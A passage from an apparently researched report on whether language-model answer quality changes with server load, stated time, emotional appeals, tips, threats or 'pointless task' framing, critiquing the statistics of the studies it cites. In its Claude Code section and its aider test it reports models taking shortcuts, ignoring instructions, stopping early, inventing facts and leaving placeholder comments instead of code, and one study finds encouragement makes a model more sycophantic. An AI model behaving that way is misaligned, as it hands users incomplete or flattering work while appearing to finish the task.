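A provider may also run the same model in different number formats on different machines. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared two common 16-bit formats and found that between 49% and 100% of answers changed, depending on the model and test. For 19% of the school math problems in GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B's answer was right in one format and wrong in the other. But a different answer is often just as good. On the HumanEval programming test, Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text in both formats for only 26.2% of problems, but the pass or fail result was the same for 97.6%.

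Rounding errors do not tend to make answers worse, so their effect should resemble that of changing the date in a prompt, with gains and losses mostly canceling out. Answers could therefore change at busy hours without the model putting in less effort. A consistent drop in quality at peak times would need a cause that tends to make answers worse, such as a switch to a more heavily compressed model.

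Outsiders can rarely see whether that has happened. The problem is clearest with open models, because many companies sell access to the same one. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Providers can differ in how they compress a model, how much context they accept and what safety filters they add. Li and colleagues measured speed, price and compatibility, and warn that their results do not show that the answers are equally good.

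### Faults in Claude in 2025

The best-documented case of a service making a model worse involves three bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. A configuration mistake on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. A compiler bug disrupted the step that shortlists the most likely next tokens and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes odd characters, broken code and a system that chose lower-quality responses too often.

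These faults lasted for days or weeks and affected only some requests. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its status page, dates one bug in Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with a larger impact from August 29. Two people could have sent the same prompt at the same moment and received answers of different quality, and someone who got a bad answer at 4 p.m. could easily have blamed the time of day.

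Anthropic said, in a passage quoted by InfoQ, that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The status page says that it never does so intentionally. The denial covers a policy of serving worse answers at busy times, but not side effects of load such as rounding. Anthropic traced the problems to specific bugs with known dates and affected models, so a daily cycle isn't needed to explain them.

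### The complaints about Claude Code in 2026

In early 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the model was taking shortcuts, ignoring instructions and stopping early. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes speculation that Anthropic was degrading its models to save scarce computing power. The company had introduced stricter usage limits at peak hours, which restrict how much people can use the model but need not affect answer quality. A spokesperson denied that Anthropic degrades its models to cope with demand. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports a similar denial about the lower default effort setting.

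The GitHub user benvanik (2026) had Claude analyze 6,852 session logs from January 30 to April 1 and reported the measurements in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

| Measure | January 30 – February 12 | February 13 – March 7 | March 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
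| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

The median reasoning length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month. A script caught phrases such as "good stopping point" 173 times after March 8 and never before. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because benvanik wrote the script in response to the problem and chose the phrases from specific incidents.

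The logs show a change in how the model worked on these projects, but they are not a controlled comparison. In March, benvanik ran many more sessions in parallel, on more projects, than in February. The number of files read per edit had also fallen from 21.8 in the first week of the logs to 6.3 in the second, before the period that benvanik considers degraded.

In April, Anthropic gave dates for the three changes it blamed: the lower default effort (March 4 to April 7), the bug that deleted earlier reasoning (March 26 to April 10), and the length instruction (April 16 to April 20). The company had lowered the default to shorten long waits that made the program look frozen, and its tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium effort. Anthropic says the changes did not affect direct access to the models through its API.

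Those three changes explain only part of the decline in benvanik's data, which began in February, before any of them. The logs also end before the length instruction appeared. Nolan reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied to a similar analysis that the model's reasoning had not shrunk and that Anthropic had only hidden it from users. But benvanik's logs contained the full reasoning until March 4, when most of the drop had already happened.

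Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason on each task, is a better candidate for the February decline. It arrived with Claude Opus 4.6 in early February. Cherny (bcherny) wrote on Hacker News about one user's sessions in which the model invented facts on turns where it did no reasoning but was correct on turns where it reasoned deeply, even though every request used high effort. Anthropic's April account does not list adaptive thinking among the causes, so its contribution is uncertain.

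A rough check of the logs by hour does not support the idea that quality falls when Americans are at work. Before March 8, the median reasoning was about 10% longer in the evening and at night than between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Pacific time. Afterwards, it was about 18% shorter in the evening and at night than during those working hours. benvanik interprets a wider spread between hours after March 8 as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load. The longest hourly median was 8.8 times the shortest, up from 2.6 times before. But the longest median, at 1 a.m., came from only 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next longest, at 6 a.m., came from 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6 again. People may also give the model different work at different hours, and measuring reasoning length can't correct for that.

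### A test that separates the two hours

An experiment can vary the stated hour and the real hour independently. Suppose researchers choose eight times of day, three hours apart. At each of them they send 40 requests in random order, five for each of eight stated hours in the system prompt, and they continue for four weeks. That gives 8,960 answers, about 30% more than Tschisgale and Wulff collected, with 1,120 for each real hour and 1,120 for each stated hour. If scores vary as much as theirs did, the standard error of the difference between two hours is

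0.260 × √(2 / 1,120) ≈ 0.011

A true difference of 0.03 would then be about 2.7 standard errors. The researchers should use many questions at one effort setting and record answer length and reasoning tokens as well as scores.

The comparison between stated hours is more reliable, because all eight versions are sent within minutes of each other and any fault in the service affects them about equally. The comparison between real hours has an effective sample size closer to 28, the number of days, than to 1,120, the number of answers, because a single bad day can lower dozens of scores together. As in the December experiment, the researchers would also need a control edit, such as changing the city. Repeating the experiment on a private copy of the model with a fixed batch size would help identify the cause.

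| Cause | Effect of the stated hour | Effect of the real hour | On a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated hour acts as a cue | Yes | No | The effect remains |
| Server load | No | Yes, repeating daily | The effect disappears |
| A bug or a new default setting | No | A shift that starts on one date and may end on another | The effect disappears |
| The service adds the real time to the prompt | Possibly | Yes, repeating daily | The effect returns if the researchers add the same text |

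Researchers outside the companies can't run a private copy of Claude or of OpenAI's closed models, but they could use response time as a rough measure of load and check whether scores are lowest when responses are slowest.

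## Do emotional appeals, tips and threats improve the work?

Recent tests usually find that emotional appeals and tips change a model's average accuracy by a percentage point or two at most, in either direction, although threats have lowered the accuracy of some small models by much more. Earlier tests, in 2023, seemed to show that a sentence such as "This is very important to my career" could improve a model's work. If any sentence that leaves the task unchanged can do that, this one should, because it is much closer than a date is to a request to try hard.

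### EmotionPrompt

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven sentences to add to the end of a prompt, a method they called EmotionPrompt. They drew on three areas of psychology. The sentence about the user's career came from work on self-monitoring, the way people adjust their behavior to the impression they make. Lines such as "Stay focused and dedicated to your goals" came from social cognitive theory, which holds that people try harder when they believe in their abilities. "Are you sure?" came from research on how people regulate emotion by reconsidering a situation.

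Two of the eleven appeals are partly instructions. One asks the model for a confidence score, and the other combines that request with the career appeal and asks for a short explanation of the answer. The combined prompt did best on the harder of the two sets of tasks, so the explanation may have helped more than the emotion.

The researchers used 45 tasks and six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4. Of the tasks, 24 came from Instruction Induction, a set of fairly simple language exercises scored by accuracy. The other 21 came from BIG-Bench, a collection of harder problems, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. The reported gains were 8% on the first set and 115% on the second. The scores behind them, averaged over the six models, are less dramatic:

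| Tasks and basic prompt | Nothing added | Average of 11 sentences | Best of 11 | Relative gain of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 7.0% |
| Instruction Induction, human-written, with five examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 9.2% |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 7.4% |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written, with five examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 8.4% |
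| BIG-Bench, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 17.3% |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 212.6% |

The last column averages 8.0% over the four Instruction Induction rows and 115% over the two BIG-Bench rows, which matches the published figures.

Nearly all of the 115% comes from the bottom row. With the machine-written prompts, the models scored only 2.39 on BIG-Bench, and the best sentence added about five points. That is a gain of 213%, but the same five points added to 51.65 would be a gain of less than 10%. Even with the best sentence, the machine-written prompts did worse than the human-written ones with nothing added. Percentage gains are misleading when the starting score is close to zero. With human-written prompts, Llama 2's BIG-Bench score rose by 2,500%, from 0.06 to an average of 1.56, which is only one and a half points out of 100.

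The published gains also use the best of the eleven sentences, so the emotional prompts had eleven chances to score well and the plain prompt had one. If the sentences only changed the score at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of eleven would be expected to beat their average by 1.59 standard deviations, or 3.2 points. In the first row of the table, the best beats the average by 3.3 points. A fair test would choose the best sentence on one set of questions and measure its effect on another.

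The average for all eleven emotional sentences is a better guide to whether they help in general. In the first row, it is only 0.3 points above the plain prompt, and three of the six models did worse with the sentences, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75 to 78.96. When the prompt included five worked examples, the average gain was about two points.

Li and colleagues also had 106 people, most of them students in their early twenties, rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions. GPT-4 answered each question once with an emotional sentence in the prompt and once without. Ratings of quality, truthfulness and responsibility were 10.9% higher on average with the emotional sentence, and the answers written with it did worse on only two questions. Having many raters makes the rating of each answer more reliable, but they all rated the same 60 answers. The sample is really 30 pairs, because GPT-4 might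 have written a better or worse pair for each question on another try.

Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw false answers from models, show an effect that looks more like reduced effort. The paper reports average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness, but these figures match the percentage-point gains when the best sentence is picked separately for each measure. For Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, the share of truthful answers rose from 77% to 82% on average, while the share that gave any information fell from 32% to 5%. With one sentence, which asked whether that was its final answer, Vicuna's answers were 100% truthful and 0% informative, which is possible because an answer that makes no claims can't be false. ChatGPT's share of informative answers rose from 53% to 68%.

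### Sentences meant to make models worse

In *The Good, The Bad, and Why* (2024), Li, Wang and colleagues from the same group tried to impair performance with EmotionAttack, which adds bad news or emotionally charged scenes to a prompt, such as "Your friend Bob is dead" or "A baby is crying sadly". The text attacks lowered scores by 10.13% on language tasks and 12.30% on reasoning tasks. A longer list of encouraging sentences raised language and reasoning scores by 13.88% and 11.76%, respectively.

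The follow-up found no clear relation between how emotionally arousing a sentence was and how well the model did. Some negative emotions improved the results, and too much happiness made them worse. If models reacted to bad news as discouraged people do, more upsetting sentences should have done more harm and happy ones none.

Another experiment in the paper raises doubts about whether the emotion matters. The researchers averaged a Llama 2 model's internal representations of the encouraging sentences and converted the average back into text. The result was gibberish that began "llamadoagneVerprise", but adding it to prompts raised scores, including GPT-4's. The researchers compare the effect to that of dopamine in the brain's reward system. A simpler explanation is that added text can help without emotional meaning a person would recognize.

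Emotional pictures lowered scores far more than text did. When an emotional picture accompanied the question, the average score of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, fell from 0.71 to 0.30 across six language tasks. Its score for writing numbers out as words fell from 1.00 to 0.05. GPT-4V still had the ability to do this, but it probably responded to the picture instead of the task, which is distraction rather than discouragement.

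### Tips and lazy code in late 2023

While users were complaining about GPT-4's laziness, a social media post suggested that models give better answers if the user offers a tip. Salinas and Morstatter tested this between December 2023 and early January 2024 for their paper *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024). They gave 11,000 questions, mostly classification tasks such as detecting sarcasm, to three sizes of Llama 2 and to ChatGPT, and added lines such as "I'm going to tip $1 for a perfect response!" They also tried edits unrelated to money.

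| Change to the prompt (accuracy, %) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| "I won't tip by the way." | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| $1 tip | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |
| Question reworded as a command | 49.4 | 54.4 | 64.3 | 78.3 |

The smallest model gained 10 points when offered a dollar and lost 6.5 when offered no tip. Rewording the question as a command, with no money involved, also raised its score by nearly 8 points, so the changes may not be a response to incentives. The largest Llama model did worse with every tip, and the loss grew with the amount. For ChatGPT, all the changes in the table were within 0.6 points.

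A classification task gives a model little chance to skip work, because the answer is only a label. Paul Gauthier, who develops the programming assistant aider, built a test of the laziness that users were complaining about. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes the test's 89 tasks, in which the model had to move a long function out of a class in a large Python file. In such tasks, a model is prone to write a comment such as "include original method body" where the code should be. A script checked that the moved function was about as long as the original, which catches most omissions.

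GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks when it wrote its edits as blocks of text to search for and replace, and 61% when it used unified diffs, a standard format that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus. The number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4. Gauthier suggests that the format helps because programs usually read diffs, and a program can't act on an informal note to fill in the rest.

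About 36 more tasks passed, but the number with lazy comments fell by only eight, from 12 to 4. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from fixing other problems, such as edits that did not apply correctly. The fall in lazy comments is about two standard errors, so "3X less lazy" is a rough estimate.

Gauthier also tried an emotional appeal saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatized by truncated code. Scores got worse with both edit formats. Gauthier does not report the size of the drop, and with 89 tasks a difference of a few points could be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. Prompts about being tireless and diligent also helped GPT-4 Turbo far less than the new edit format did.

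### Emotional framing in newer models

EmotionPrompt encourages the model or tells it that the stakes are high. Users more often mention how they feel, which Zhao, Yang and colleagues studied in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026). They placed a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before each question. The main experiment tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks covering mathematics, general reasoning, medicine, reading, everyday knowledge and social situations.

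In most cases, accuracy hardly moved. The results on GSM8K, the school math test, also include OpenAI's gpt-oss:

| Model (accuracy on GSM8K, %) | No emotion | Sadness | Anger | Range over six emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.97 | 95.42 | 94.77 | 94.62–95.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.00 | 94.82 | 94.62 | 94.62–95.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.93 | 94.14 | 93.78 | 93.74–94.15 |
| gpt-oss | 94.67 | 93.77 | 92.87 | 92.87–94.90 |

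For the three main models, no emotion changed the score by more than half a point, which luck could easily do. By the √(c / n) formula used above for dates, a churn of only 4% on GSM8K's 1,319 problems gives the change in score a standard deviation of 0.55 points. Anger lowered gpt-oss's score by 1.8 points, about three times that standard deviation, but this was the largest of 24 changes. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the prompt made little difference. Paraphrasing the question lowered scores more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points, perhaps because some paraphrases made the problem harder to follow.

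The effects varied most on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions. The same emotion raised one model's score there and lowered another's. Scores on OpenBookQA, which tests everyday knowledge, were slightly more likely to fall than rise.

Zhao and colleagues found that stronger emotional wording caused only small and inconsistent shifts in scores on medical exam questions. They compared "I am sad", "I am very sad" and "I am extremely sad", and the same three levels for the other emotions. GPT-4o had written the sentences for the main experiment, so they also checked whether that explained the weak results. Qwen3-14B scored about the same with GPT-4o's sentences as with ones written by four graduate students. That comparison had only 219 usable questions, so it could have missed a difference of two or three points.

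The study's positive result comes from choosing an emotion for each question. The researchers ran every training question with all six emotions and recorded which ones led to a correct answer. They then trained a small network to predict which emotion would work best from the text of a question. On new questions, the network picked one emotion and the model answered once. This matched or beat the average score of the six fixed emotions on all five benchmarks they tried.

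The network must choose an emotion before seeing the scores, so a real gain means that it learned something predictable. Picking the best result afterward can show a gain even when no emotion is better than another. Suppose a model always gets the same 90% of questions right and the same 4% wrong, and its answer to each remaining question is a separate coin flip for each emotion. Any single emotion would score about 93%, but counting a question as correct if any of the six emotions worked would give 95.9%.

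The network may simply have learned to favor one emotion, though. If one emotion works slightly better than the others on a benchmark, always choosing it would also beat the average of the six. A stricter test would compare the network with the single emotion that worked best on the training questions. Another would have the network choose among six neutral sentences, which would show whether emotion contributes to the improvement.

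*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that joy and encouragement make GPT-4o mini more accurate but also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to say what the user wants to hear. Accuracy changed by between −0.1% and 2.2%. The largest change was a rise from 0.91 to 0.93, but scores without emotional text already varied from 0.89 to 0.93 between comparisons. The researchers did no significance tests.

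To measure sycophancy, the researchers had the model compare its feedback on arguments, math solutions and poems with and without the emotional text and pick the more positive version. A score of 0.5 means no difference. Encouragement written by GPT-4o mini scored 0.61 to 0.73. Encouragement written by people scored 0.53 on arguments, 0.48 on math and 0.39 on poems, so it made the feedback on math and poems less positive. The same model wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, so it is hard to know whether the pattern would hold elsewhere.

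### Payments and threats in newer models

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when threatened. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School tested this idea, along with the effect of tips. According to their lab's summary, *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, they compared a plain prompt with eight additions, including a trillion-dollar tip and threats to kick a puppy, punch the model or report it to HR. They ran five models 25 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro.

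Each test had 40 comparisons with the plain prompt, of which five were statistically significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. Chance alone would produce about two per test at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the effects are probably real, but they do not form a useful pattern. One of the significant GPQA results was a difference of only 4 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, between the plain prompt and the career sentence from EmotionPrompt. A fake email threatening to shut the model down sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because the models responded to the email instead of answering the question.

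The biggest improvement was about 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro. The prompt cast the model as an expert whose mother needed expensive cancer treatment and promised a billion dollars for good work. It also told the model to complete the task fully and said that its predecessor had died for not checking its work. Because the prompt combined all of these, the gain could have come from the implied instruction to check the answer.

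In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) promised 23 models a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer. They used eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including adding numbers, counting zeros and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Average accuracy was 68.6% with the promised bonus and 68.1% when they told the models there was no pay. When the prompt also described the model as a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% with or without the promised bonus. Each version of the prompt had 3,680 answers, so the standard error of a difference is at most 1.1 points, and an average effect of more than about two points is unlikely.

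The researchers checked whether gains in some models offset losses in others. Most differences for a single model and task were within 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20, and they were spread evenly around zero. This is evidence against large opposing effects, but 20 answers are far too few to measure a moderate effect in any one model.

Belotti and colleagues conclude that a model always exerts maximum effort because its architecture fixes the computation for each query. That is wrong for models that reason before they answer, since the number of reasoning tokens varies and an effort setting can change it. Their experiment left little room for this variation because it set adjustable models to high effort, capped the output at 2,048 tokens and marked anything longer as wrong. A model that reasoned longer because it was offered money could therefore have lost points.

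Threats had larger effects in *Mind Your Tone*, where Dobariya and Kumar (2026) prefaced 570 MMLU questions with sentences in seven tones and ran each version ten times.

| Model (accuracy, %) | No added sentence | Threat | Flattery | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 64.2 | 60.5 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 79.3 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
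| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

The 11-point fall for GPT-5-nano is too big to be luck. Even if 20% of its answers had switched between right and wrong at random, the standard deviation of the change would be only 1.9 points. The 1.3-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash is less certain because it amounts to only seven or eight questions. All ten runs used the same 570 questions, so the gain might not hold on other questions.

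Fear of punishment doesn't explain the losses well, because flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score even more than the threats did, and it also lowered GPT-5-nano's by four points. The threats and the flattery were much longer than most of the other additions, so they may have distracted the smaller models from the question. But length can't explain all of the losses, since short insults also lowered both models' scores by about four points. Dobariya and Kumar told the models to reply with only a letter, so answer length can't show whether the models did less work, though counting GPT-5-nano's reasoning tokens could.

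Rudeness without threats usually matters less. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested polite, neutral and rude versions of 1,446 questions on three models. Rudeness significantly reduced accuracy only in some humanities subjects, and only for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout. The effect largely lost significance when the subjects were pooled.

### Why the early and late results differ

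The early results disagree much less with the later ones when both are scored the same way. With human-written prompts and no examples, the average EmotionPrompt sentence added 0.3 points on Instruction Induction and 0.5 on BIG-Bench. Changes that small would fit easily among the 2026 results. The headline gains came from dividing by very low scores and from choosing the best of eleven sentences.

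Small tests can also exaggerate the effect of tone. In an earlier study with 50 questions, Dobariya and Kumar found that GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a gap of two questions. When they repeated the comparison on the same questions in February 2026, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%.

Part of the difference comes from the models. A weak model is unsure of more answers, so added text can change more of them. Added dates, for example, changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers mainly on questions where it had low confidence. A strong model may also have little room to improve, since one that already scores 95% can gain at most five points. But age is not the deciding factor, because GPT-5-nano is much newer than GPT-4 and reacted far more strongly to threats than GPT-4o did.

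If some combinations of model, subject and phrase reliably help and others reliably hurt, the gains and losses will cancel in a large study, leaving an average effect near zero. Early studies tended to highlight the combinations that helped.

### What an average of zero leaves open

A null average does not show that a phrase has no effect on any particular question. Meincke and colleagues found that accuracy on single questions rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35 when they changed the prompt. These swings sound enormous, but each rests on 25 answers per prompt. If a model gets a question right half the time, the standard error of the difference between two prompts is

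√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 25) ≈ 0.14, or 14 percentage points

Among 198 such questions, the largest gain from chance alone would be about 2.7 standard errors, or 39 points. Scores on easier and harder questions vary less, but the researchers also tested eight additions and five models, which made large chance differences more likely. The largest differences are therefore weak evidence that a phrase affects results on a particular question.

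Researchers could settle whether the swings came from luck by taking the questions with the largest swings and collecting a few hundred new answers to each with both prompts. Most of the swings that came from luck would disappear, leaving those caused by a real interaction between a phrase and a question. Even then, a user who doesn't know the answer would need a way to predict which phrase suits which question, and so far only Zhao and colleagues have attempted that, with a small network.

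These averages are also weak evidence about effort, because most of the tests measure only whether the answer is right. A promised tip could make a model write a longer explanation, or a threat could make it skip a check, without changing which multiple-choice answer it picks. Of the experiments on appeals, tips and threats, only Gauthier's was designed to detect missing work, and in it the appeal made the results worse.

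## What happens when a model is told that it is tired or that its work is pointless?

In one study of five older models, the models wrote less and an AI judge scored their answers slightly lower when a prompt said that their work was pointless. Part of this effect may be plain obedience, because one of the prompts also said that trying hard was useless. No study seems to have run the more direct test, in which the prompt says only that the model is tired. Studies of role-play show that models can imitate people who know less than they do, but often do it badly unless the prompt makes clear what such a person gets wrong.

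### The missing test of tiredness

No known controlled experiment has tested whether telling a model that it is "tired" or "burned out", or giving it a night-shift persona, affects its work. Researchers could easily test this by adding "You are exhausted after a long shift" to the system prompt in half the runs and an unrelated sentence of the same length in the other half, then comparing the work.

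Most work that uses the word "fatigue" is not about telling a model that it is tired. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) defines fatigue as a gradual loss of coherence and reliability while a model writes a very long output. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, an informal test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, applies the term to long sessions.

The closest controlled test told a model that it was drunk or on drugs. In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) told GPT-5-mini in one sentence that it was under the influence of alcohol, cannabis, cocaine or LSD. The control prompt described it as sober. In each condition, the model answered 100 school science questions from ARC-Challenge and had to end each response with a line giving the letter of its answer.

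| Stated condition | Correct answers out of 100 | Answers without a letter | Accuracy when there was a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 45 | 21 | 57% |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25% |

Missing letters explain about 22 of the 35 lost points, because even at its sober accuracy of 57%, the model would have got only 23 right among the 40 alcohol answers that included a letter. The other 13 points may not reflect bad reasoning either. The scoring script could take the first option letter it found, which in rambling text might be a stray one, such as the word "A". Random letters would score about 25% on four-option questions.

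Doudkin also capped each answer at 300 tokens. In OpenAI's API, such a cap normally includes the hidden reasoning, which may be why even the sober condition reached only 45% on school science. The drug sentences also suggested a way of talking (the alcohol one was loose and conversational), so a model that chatted in character could reach the cap before it gave a letter. Sixty of the alcohol answers trailed off mid-thought, failing to finish in the required format, which doesn't look much like reduced effort. The cannabis answers were the longest, with a median of 268 characters.

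### Asking models how motivated they are

For the largest relevant study, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues compiled 1,305 short tasks in 15 categories. These included programming, stories, puzzles, dull work such as counting from one to a billion, and requests that a chatbot cannot or should not carry out. The researchers ran the tasks on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

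Each model rated its motivation to do a task from 1 to 100 and did the task in a separate session. It then gave another rating after being shown its own answer. GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including completeness, attention to detail and effort. The average of the seven grades measured overall performance.

The ratings were far from random. When a model rated the same task twice, the two ratings correlated at 0.88 on average. They also had some relation to the work:

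| Correlation of self-rated motivation with | Rating before the task | Rating after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Judged overall performance | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Judged effort | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Length in tokens | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share. Self-rated motivation thus accounts for 11% to 17% of the variation in judged performance between tasks, and 3% to 9% of the variation in length.

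These figures don't show that a more motivated model works harder, because the tasks differ so much. Of the 1,305 tasks, 169 involved physical actions and 70 were illegal or unethical. When models explained their lowest ratings, typical words included "capable", "physical" and "illegal". A model that cannot walk a dog will report low motivation to do it, and the judge will probably give its answer a low mark too, however much work went into it. The model could also base its ratings after the task on the quality of the answer it had just read.

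The ratings also resemble what people expect of other people. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 participants how motivated either a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the answers about people and 0.39 with the answers about AI. Participants expected an AI system to have little interest in volunteering at an animal shelter, but the models reported high motivation to do it. The ratings plausibly repeat, in part, how people write about such tasks. If so, they are poor evidence about anything inside the model that drives its work.

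### Telling models that a task is pointless

The second part of the study is more informative because the task stays the same and only the sentence before it changes. Nahum and colleagues wrote ten such sentences. In the futility sentence, they told the model that the task was probably too difficult and that its effort made no real difference, "so there is no point in trying hard". In another, they called the task meaningless. The other eight were meant to motivate, for example by promising $1,000, threatening punishment or appealing to guilt. The control condition had no added sentence. The table gives averages over all five models.

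| Added sentence | Self-rated motivation before the task (1–100) | Judged performance (1–7) | Judged effort (1–7) | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 5.41 | 5.56 | 541 |
| Competition | 84 | 5.39 | 5.58 | 534 |
| Purpose | 85 | 5.34 | 5.54 | 549 |
| Encouragement | 84 | 5.34 | 5.58 | 521 |
| Guilt | 82 | 5.33 | 5.54 | 524 |
| Reward of $1,000 | 82 | 5.22 | 5.42 | 523 |
| Loss of money | 91 | 5.18 | 5.43 | 569 |
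| Futility | 68 | 5.16 | 5.38 | 465 |
| Legacy | 79 | 5.15 | 5.20 | 412 |
| Meaninglessness | 56 | 5.00 | 5.08 | 381 |
| Punishment | 87 | 4.87 | 4.96 | 411 |

The futility sentence made answers 14% shorter and lowered judged performance by 0.25 points, while the meaninglessness sentence made them 30% shorter and lowered it by 0.41 points. All five models did worse on all three measures with either sentence, and the differences were statistically significant.

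The drop in quality is still small compared with the ordinary variation between answers. For GPT-4o, the futility sentence lowered the average mark by 0.24 points. Judging by the study's t-statistic, the change on a single task had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so a user who compared two answers could easily find the one given after that sentence better.

The size of the effect also depended on the model. Calling the task meaningless shortened GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers by about 40%, but Mistral 7B's by only 9%. Encouraging sentences raised GPT-4o's judged effort from 5.83 to 5.97 but slightly lowered its overall mark, and they lowered both scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

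A separate experiment let models choose between two tasks. When one task came with the futility sentence, models picked that task 12.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% with no sentence. A $1,000 reward raised the figure to 81%.

### Other explanations for the drop

Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation and that lowering it impairs their effort and performance, but this fits poorly with their own table. The threat of punishment raised self-rated motivation from 75 to 87, yet it produced the lowest marks and shortened the answers by almost a quarter. Across the control and the eight motivating sentences, the average rating and the average mark correlate at about −0.4. Nine points are too few to establish a negative relation, but there is no sign of a positive one. GPT-4o even rated its motivation higher with the futility sentence than without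 it (86 against 82), and still wrote shorter, worse answers. The sentences changed both the ratings and the work, but the change in ratings apparently doesn't explain the change in the work.

Some of the drop may come from adding any sentence at all, rather than from discouragement. All ten sentences lowered the average mark, including those about competition and purpose, and the study didn't test a neutral sentence, such as a remark about the weather. The eight motivating sentences are a rough substitute, with answers averaging 5.23 points and 505 tokens. Compared with those averages, the futility sentence had almost no effect on quality, lowering the mark by 0.07 points, and made answers 8% shorter. The meaninglessness sentence still lowered the mark by 0.23 points and made answers 25% shorter.

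An irrelevant sentence could lower an answer's score if the judge doesn't see that sentence. The judge's prompt template has places only for the task and the answer, so it may not have included the added sentence. An answer that thanked the user for a reward would then have looked off topic.

The judge may also have given longer answers higher marks for quality just because they were longer. Its instructions reserved the top mark for effort for answers that were "exceptionally detailed, thorough", so a short answer was unlikely to get it, and its marks for effort and for the quality of the result correlated at 0.81. But length cannot explain all of the lower marks, because the threat of losing money made answers 5% longer and still lowered performance by 0.22 points. The legacy sentence also shortened answers far more than the futility sentence did, for the same loss of quality. The judge,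 GPT-4o, was one of the five models tested, but marks fell for the other four too, so a bias toward its own answers cannot be the main cause.

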